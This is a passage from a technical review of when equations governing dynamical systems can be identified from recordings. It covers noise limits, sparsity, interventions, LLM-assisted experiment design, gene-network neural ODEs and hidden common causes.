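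For linear laws, the test recognised identifiable recordings at noise levels below 0.1 but ambiguous ones only up to about 0.00001. For analytic laws, which require more derivatives, the limits were 0.000001 and 0.000000001. With realistic noise, a researcher can sometimes confirm that a recording identifies a linear law but can almost never confirm that it does not. The thresholds also depend on constants that the researcher must estimate.

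### Waves and diffusion

A recording of a profile over time and one space dimension has an advantage over a single trajectory of a few variables, because the pair $(u, u_x)$ can sweep out an area instead of a curve. Scholl and colleagues prove that a recording identifies $u_t = F(u, u_x)$ among analytic laws if $u$ and $u_x$ vary independently near at least one point. The profile $u = (x + bt)e^{at}$ passes this test if $a$ is not zero. A travelling wave fails it because $u$ and $u_x$ both depend only on $x - ct$. If the law may also depend on $u_{xxx}$, as in the Korteweg–de Vries equation, no recording can pass the test, since three functions of two coordinates cannot vary independently.

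The shape of the profile matters even for linear laws. Take $u_t = au + bu_{xx}$. If the profile is proportional to $\sin kx$, then $u_{xx} = -k^2u$, and the recording determines only $a - bk^2$. A profile that contains both $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ determines $a - b$ and $a - 4b$, and therefore both coefficients. *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?* (2022) shows more generally that one solution observed at two times determines constant coefficients if the initial profile contains enough such waves. If the coefficients vary from place to place, finding them at each place requires observations at several times, between which the derivatives of $u$ there differ enough.

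Diffusion removes this information. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one unit of time shrinks the $\sin x$ component by a factor of 2.7 and the $\sin 5x$ component by a factor of about 70 billion. *IDENT Review* (2025) reports that all the profiles in one diffusing solution stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear space whose dimension grows no faster than $|\log \varepsilon|^2$. Reducing the measurement error from one thousandth to one millionth therefore only quadruples this limit. For waves that travel without spreading out, the corresponding limit grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, so one solution can contain much more information.

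Morina and colleagues study networks that represent a law as a written formula. They prove that, as the measurements become complete and free of noise, training recovers a law with the smallest penalty among the laws that fit and that the network can express. This is the true law only under an additional identifiability condition, so better measurements alone are not enough to determine the true law.

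### Whether discovery requires chaos

Shumaylov and colleagues claim in their paper's title that discovery requires chaos, and Morina and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that governing equations are generally discoverable only from chaotic systems. Gallo and colleagues, however, recovered the Lorenz-84 equations from a large cycle with no chaos. These results are compatible because they concern different classes of candidate equations.

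For continuous laws, the theorem requires a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every state, which is weaker than chaos. For example, two clock hands, one turning once an hour and the other $\sqrt{2}$ times an hour, eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of angles, so an endless recording identifies the law among all continuous laws for the two angles. But two pairs of hands that start close together stay equally close, so the system is not chaotic. Shumaylov and colleagues write that sensitivity to the starting state matters little for their results. Several recordings can replace one if the state space splits into finitely many regions, each with a trajectory that covers it.

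Analytic laws need less coverage, as the damped oscillator shows, and laws built from a short list of candidate terms need less still. A recording of $dx/dt = x - x^2$ that visits two populations other than 0 identifies the law if the only candidate terms are $x$ and $x^2$. Shumaylov and colleagues accept that a restricted or sparse search can succeed without chaos. An unpenalised network needs the most coverage. Its training may favour smooth functions and so give good rates near the recorded states, but none of these theorems guarantees that.

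### The coverage that feature sparsity requires

Feature sparsity restricts which variables enter each equation but leaves the function of those variables free. If an equation has $k$ inputs, an undetected bump can depend only on those inputs, so the recording has to cover only their combinations. If we divide each variable's range into ten intervals, an equation with two inputs has 100 combinations to cover. Lorenz-96 with 40 variables has $10^{40}$ combinations in total, but each equation has four inputs and so only 10,000 combinations.

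If a rate of change depends on only one variable, a finite recording determines that dependence over the variable's whole recorded range, because the variable passes through every value between its lowest and its highest. In the oscillator, $dx/dt$ cannot be a function of $x$ alone, since the system passes through $x = 0$ in both directions. A function of $y$ alone does fit, and the circle determines it for every $y$ between $-1$ and $1$. By the same argument, $dy/dt$ is a function of $x$ alone, determined for every $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. A learner that allows any continuous function but minimises the number of inputs therefore finds the true law throughout the square where $x$ and $y$ are between $-1$ and $1$, although the recording visited only the circle. The law remains undetermined outside the square.

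This works only because the true law is sparse. For the planet on a circular orbit, the same learner would return the false spring law.

The choice of variables also affects how much a recording determines. When the predator–prey equations are written in terms of $\ln A$ and $\ln B$, each has one input. The recording from $(1, 1.5)$, in which the prey range from 0.66 to 1.44 and the predators from 1.5 to 2.6, then determines both equations over that whole rectangle. In terms of $A$ and $B$, each equation has two inputs, and the same recording determines nothing off the loop it traces.

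Equations in the same system can need different amounts of coverage. In the Lorenz system, $dx/dt$ depends only on $x$ and $y$, while the other two rates depend on all three variables. The attractor's projection onto the $x$-$y$ plane covers an area, so an infinitely long recording identifies the function for $dx/dt$ on that area among all continuous functions of $x$ and $y$. It does not identify the other two functions among continuous functions of all three variables, because the attractor has zero volume.

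A recording can cover the true inputs without showing which inputs are the true ones. To rule out a wrong set of inputs, it must contain states where those inputs have the same values but the rate is different, as the oscillator's recording does at $x = 0$. When two quantities decay together, each takes every value between 1 and 0, but the recording contains no such states because the two quantities are always equal.

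## Interventions and new experiments that separate rival laws

For the two quantities that decay together, one recording from a new starting state identified the true law, which more data of the same kind could not do. Even a single measurement can be enough, because the four sparse laws that fit the decay from $(1, 1)$ give different rates at the state $(1, 0)$: $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$. Measuring both rates there to within 0.4 identifies the true law.

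### How many states fix a linear law

The rates of change at any $n$ linearly independent states determine a linear law $dx/dt = Mx$ with $n$ variables. If the states are the columns of a matrix $X$ and their rates are the columns of $Y$, then $Y = MX$. Since $X$ has an inverse, $M = YX^{-1}$.

The three-variable example of Qiu and colleagues, where two laws share a trajectory from $(1, 1, 1)$, shows how this works. That trajectory stays in a plane. Because the law is linear, the recording gives the rates at every state in the plane but at none outside it. One new measurement at $(1, 0, 0)$ completes the set:

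| State | Rates of change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 2, 4)$ | original recording |
| $(0, 1, 2)$ | $(-1, 0, 1)$ | original recording |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 2, 3)$ | new experiment |

The rates at $(1, 0, 0)$ are the first column of $M$. Subtracting them from the first row gives $(0, 0, 1)$, the rates at $(0, 1, 1)$. Subtracting these from the second row gives the third column, $(-1, 0, 0)$, and the second column must then be $(1, 0, 1)$. The rival law predicts $(1, 0, 2)$ at the new state, so the measurement rules it out.

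Some laws can be identified only with recordings from several different starting states. If $m$ independent combinations of the variables change at the same exponential rate, at least $m$ recordings are necessary. For example, identifying the law for ten variables that all decay at the same rate takes ten recordings.

### What a control input adds

An experimenter who can push the system while it runs may need only one recording. The law becomes

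$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx + Bu(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is the known strength of the push and $B$ lists how strongly it acts on each variable. Suppose the push acts only on $x$ in the decaying pair, so $dx/dt = -x + u$ and $dy/dt = -y$. If $u$ is a sine wave, $x$ moves away from $y$, and one recording from $(1, 1)$ determines every coefficient. If the push acts equally on both, they stay equal and the ambiguity remains.

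A constant push also fails if $B$ is unknown. Under this push, $x = u + (1-u)e^{-t}$ and $y = e^{-t}$, so $x - (1-u)y = u$ at all times, and the data cannot separate the effect of the push from those of $x$ and $y$.

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* works out exactly what a single experiment determines. Let $k$ be the dimension of the visible subspace, the smallest invariant subspace that contains the starting state and the directions of the push. The push must vary enough that no fixed combination of $u$ and its first $k$ derivatives is zero throughout. The experiment then determines $B$ and the effect of $M$ on every state in the visible subspace, and nothing else. If we choose new axes whose first $k$ directions span that subspace, the laws consistent with the experiment are exactly those with the matrix

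$$\begin{pmatrix} M_V & \Theta \\ 0 & \Psi \end{pmatrix}$$

where the data fix $M_V$, and $\Theta$ and $\Psi$ can contain any numbers. That leaves $n(n-k)$ free numbers. For the decaying pair with equal pushes, $n = 2$ and $k = 1$, so there are two, one for each equation. With several experiments, the surviving laws are those consistent with all of them.

A recording can determine part of the law in this sense without determining any of the arrows. In the three-variable example, the recording determines the dynamics in two of the three directions, but all nine coefficients of $M$ remain unknown. We could forecast reliably from any state in the plane without knowing which variable influences which.

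The paper tests this on simulated sparse systems of ten variables, with five to ten visible directions. On noise-free data, SINDy and two other methods that solve for the matrix directly recovered the visible part almost exactly, but their error on the full matrix stayed large unless every direction was visible. A neural ODE with linear units also had errors on the visible part, and it did not reproduce the training recording perfectly.

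In systems where the push could not reach every direction, the starting state strongly affected whether one experiment could identify the whole law. One experiment was enough in 27 percent of cases when a quarter of the variables started at non-zero values, 52 percent when half did, and 100 percent when all did. An experimenter should therefore start every variable away from zero if possible.

### Choosing the experiment where candidates disagree

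For nonlinear laws there is seldom a formula for the missing states, so a common approach is to keep several candidate laws that fit the data and run the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If two predicted trajectories are a distance $d$ apart, the true trajectory must be at least $d/2$ from one of them. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) applies this idea to a single equation with uncertain constants by treating different sets of constants as rival models.

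Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, automated this for equation discovery. Their program starts with 20 samples from one trajectory and repeats a loop ten times:

1. A language model proposes up to three sets of mathematical operations, such as multiplication and sine. It does not write the equations.
2. PySR fits one candidate law with each set.
3. The program simulates the candidates from possible starting states and scores how much they disagree.
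4. It runs the true system from the highest-scoring state and adds 20 new samples to the data.
5. It tells the language model which operations have worked well or badly so far.

For candidates $i$ and $j$, the disagreement at a starting state is essentially

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \hat\tau_i - \hat\tau_j \rVert^2}{Ld\,\lVert \bar\tau \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat\tau_i$ is the predicted trajectory of candidate $i$, $\bar\tau$ is the average prediction, $L$ is the number of steps and $d$ the number of variables. The score is the median over all pairs. Scoring every state would take too long, so the program scores ten out of 256 random ones.

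The tests used 122 simulated systems without noise. The table gives the percentage of equations whose form was correct, ignoring the values of the constants.

| Method | Data | ODEBench (63 systems) | ODEBase (59 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | one trajectory | 20.1 | 10.2 |
| PySR | one trajectory | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| PySR, query by committee | chosen starting states | 22.6 | 21.5 |
| PySR, Bayesian optimisation | chosen starting states | 62.3 | 65.0 |
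| LLM-ACES with GPT-4o-mini | chosen starting states | 70.8 | 66.1 |
| LLM-ACES with Qwen3-32B | chosen starting states | 69.2 | 69.5 |

Query by committee also looks for disagreement among candidates, but it did barely better than plain PySR on ODEBench. Disagreement is useful only if the candidates are good. If every candidate shares the same mistake, their predictions agree and the disagreement score stays low despite the error. Abhyankar and colleagues also point out that one implausible candidate can dominate the score and send the search to uninformative states.

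On a subset of 30 systems, LLM-ACES recovered the correct form of 26. It recovered 23 with random starting states instead of chosen ones, and 23 without the language model. Most of the benefit of new data therefore seems to come from having several starting states, and choosing them well adds a little. Each figure comes from one run per system, so a difference of three could be partly luck.

Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, compared rules for choosing the next experiment, assuming the form of the equation was already known. With 1 percent noise, the typical error in the constants was 0.0088 for random choice, 0.0028 for disagreement and 0.0016 for A-optimal design, a standard statistical rule. A-optimal design picks the experiment that minimises the total expected variance of the estimated constants. The comparison favours this rule because the error measure is close to what it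 minimises.

### When no experiment of the same kind helps

Shetty and Braga-Neto also found that the first trajectory already determined the constants in 60 of the 62 ODEBench systems that have any. The RC circuit, an electrical circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, was one exception. Its law is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{c_0 - x/c_1}{c_2}$$

Only $c_0/c_2$ and $1/(c_1c_2)$ affect the rate, so we cannot determine all three constants from any starting state. The vector field is identifiable here, so the ambiguity matters only for predicting the effect of changing one component, such as the capacitor.

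In their drug example, the concentration in the blood after a patient swallows a dose depends on the fraction absorbed, $F$, and the volume it spreads through, $V$, only through $F/V$. The pairs $F = 0.6$, $V = 30$ and $F = 0.3$, $V = 15$ therefore give identical curves, and neither denser sampling nor a longer recording can separate them. But if a doctor injects the same dose into a vein, all of it enters the blood, and the initial concentration is twice as high with the smaller volume. Measuring that concentration gives $V$, and the oral data then give $F$. An automated search that can choose only the timing of oral doses could not distinguish the two pairs.

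### Holding a variable fixed

In the four-variable example, $x_3$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ throughout the recording that starts at $(1, 1, 2, 0)$, and the sparsest fit wrongly makes $x_4$ depend on $x_3$ alone. Three equations for $x_3$ also tie. The table gives the rate that each candidate predicts at that starting point, with and without an intervention.

| Candidate equation | Undisturbed | $x_3$ held at 0 | $x_1$ held at 0 |
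|---|---|---|---|
| $dx_3/dt = -x_1 - 2x_2$ (true) | $-3$ | overridden | $-2$ |
| $dx_3/dt = -x_2 - x_3$ | $-3$ | overridden | $-3$ |
| $dx_3/dt = x_1 - 2x_3$ | $-3$ | overridden | $-4$ |
| $dx_4/dt = x_1 + x_2$ (true) | $2$ | $2$ | $1$ |
| $dx_4/dt = x_3$ | $2$ | $0$ | $2$ |

Holding $x_3$ at zero shows which equation for $x_4$ is correct, but it cannot do the same for $x_3$, because the intervention overrides that variable's equation. Holding $x_1$ at zero identifies the correct equations for both. Holding $x_4$ would identify neither, since $x_4$ influences nothing.

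Aliee and colleagues used interventions to test C-NODE after training, but the recordings of those interventions can also be used for training. Each equation is then fitted to all the data except the recordings in which the experimenter held that equation's variable fixed.

Identifying a system may take fewer interventions than it has variables. Salehkaleybar (2026), in *One Intervention per Component is Enough*, studies linear systems with random disturbances, where the data are only snapshots of the settled system. A component is a group of variables in which each one influences all the others, directly or through other members of the group. Intervening once in each component, by cutting the arrows into one variable, generally determines every coefficient up to a common factor. Snapshots cannot determine that factor because a system that runs twice as fast settles into the same distribution.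 The proof requires a single component upstream of all the others, and technical conditions that Salehkaleybar checks numerically but does not prove to be typical.

### Learning a gene network from perturbed cells

Biologists can now increase or reduce the activity of individual genes on a large scale. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations*, trained a neural ODE called PerturbODE on such data. Its vector field is

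$$\frac{dy}{dt} = A\,\sigma\big(\alpha \circ (By - \beta)\big) + s - Wy$$

The vector $y$ lists the activity of each gene. The matrix $B$ combines the genes into 200 modules, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that switches each module on gradually, where $\beta$ sets its threshold and $\alpha$ its steepness. The matrix $A$ passes the effect of the modules back to the genes, $W$ makes each gene's activity decay, and $s$ is the input to the genes the experimenter activated. Only $s$ changes between experiments. Lin and colleagues infer the gene network from the product $A\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,B$, with an L1 penalty on $B$ to make it sparser.

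The training data come from an atlas for which biologists overactivated 1,836 transcription factors in human stem cells, mostly one per cell, and measured more than a million cells a week later. Lin and colleagues used 812 genes. Nobody can follow a single cell over that week, so the model moves a cloud of untreated cells forward in time. The loss is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and observed clouds, which measures how far the cells in one cloud would have to move to match the other.

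PerturbODE recovered a larger share of the arrows in three small, experimentally confirmed human networks than the other methods did, but these networks list only true arrows and so cannot be used to detect false ones. A second test compared the inferred arrows with records of which transcription factors bind near which genes. PerturbODE did best on 79 genes involved in early development, but on a larger set it was only about as good as GENIE3, which predicts each gene's expression from that of the others with random forests and does not model the interventions.

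The next table shows the percentage of reported arrows that the binding data did not support, for 223 genes.

| Share of possible arrows kept | PerturbODE | GENIE3 | DCDFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 39% | 55.4 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| about 8% | 52.5 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| about 4% | 50.2 | 55.0 | 58.7 |

DCDFG learns a network without feedback loops from perturbation data. About half of the arrows in PerturbODE's network lack support from binding data, and that share hardly falls when only the strongest arrows are kept, so an arrow's strength is a poor guide to whether it is real. Binding is also an imperfect reference, since a protein can bind near a gene without regulating it.

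PerturbODE predicted new interventions better than expected from its network scores. For ten transcription factors whose activation was not in its training data, its median error (Wasserstein distance) was 84, compared with 113 for a simple linear baseline, 91 for the large pretrained model scGPT and 65 for GEARS, which also uses a database of known gene functions. But on three of the ten, PerturbODE's error was about 245 to 300, higher than every other method's.

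So a partly wrong network can give useful predictions for many interventions. *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) analyses a linear relative of this model with $r$ modules. It proves that $r$ suitable interventions almost surely determine the law if the decay rates and the interventions are known, and that $r - 2$ are not enough. The atlas has far more interventions than PerturbODE has modules, but the theorem does not cover nonlinear models or cells that may not have settled after a week.

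### Interventions that do more than intended

Many interventions are impossible. Astronomers cannot move a planet, and doctors cannot stop a patient's heart to see what depends on it. They have to use natural variation instead, such as the changing distance between a comet and the Sun.

An intervention may change variables other than its target. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) notes that gene edits can hit the wrong genes and that chemicals can affect processes beyond their intended target. Suppose a chemical meant to hold $x_3$ at zero in the four-variable example also holds $x_1$ and $x_2$ at zero. Then $x_4$ stops rising under the true law too, and the experiment appears to confirm the false one.

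Researchers disagree about how much it matters when an intervention hits the wrong target. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) treats the targets as known, because off-target effects are minimal in one widely used type of gene experiment. In simulations for *PACER* (2026), randomly mislabelling the target of up to half the samples barely changed the learned graph. But random mistakes partly average out, whereas a real edit that hits a wrong gene tends to hit the same one every time.

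Even when an intervention is precise, measuring late can make an indirect influence look direct. For example, if we hold the drug in the gut at zero, then hours later the urine has almost stopped gaining drug, although there is no arrow from the gut to the urine. *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions* (2026) tries to remove such indirect effects by adjusting for the other genes that respond. Its guarantee requires each intervention to act only on its assigned target and to be independent of unmeasured causes.

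### Hidden common causes

An unmeasured variable can produce a false law that passes every identifiability test so far. Suppose a hormone $z$, which nobody measures, activates two genes $x$ and $y$ that do not affect each other:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -z, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = z - 2x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = z - y$$

From $z = 1$, $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the recorded genes follow $x = e^{-t}$ and $y = te^{-t}$. These satisfy no linear relation, so only one linear law in $x$ and $y$ fits:

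$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - y$$

It is sparse, with three of four possible arrows, and it looks like a simple mechanism in which $x$ activates $y$. It forecasts later times perfectly. It also passes on new recordings with any starting value of $y$, as long as $x$ and $z$ start equal. But its arrow from $x$ to $y$ is false, and an intervention shows this:

| Experiment | True $y$ at $t = 1$ | True $y$ at $t = 3$ | Predicted $y$ at $t = 1$ | Predicted $y$ at $t = 3$ |
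|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| $x$ held at 0 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ held at 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Keeping $x$ active would have no effect on $y$. Neither more undisturbed data nor a stronger sparsity penalty would recover the true law, because it depends on a variable missing from the candidates' inputs.

The intervention also shows that a variable is missing. With $x$ held fixed, $y$ rises and then falls back through the same values. No law $dy/dt = f(y)$ allows this, so another variable must be changing.

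Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study when the arrows among the measured variables can be identified without an intervention, in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear ODE Systems with Hidden Confounders*. They assume that the measured variables do not influence the hidden ones, and that the hidden variables have no feedback loops or effects on themselves. The hidden influence is then a polynomial in time, so we can add $1$, $t$, $t^2$ and so on to the measured variables and apply a version of the usual test for linear systems. They prove an exact condition for this to work, and extend the approach to hidden influences with certain other known shapes.

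The method depends on knowing the shape of the hidden influence over time, which is $e^{-t}$ in the hormone example. If we add $e^{-t}$ to the recorded variables, it equals $x$ at every time, so we cannot tell from the recording whether $y$ responds to $x$ or to the hormone. Allowing for the hidden cause replaces a single wrong answer with a known ambiguity, which we can resolve by holding $x$ fixed.
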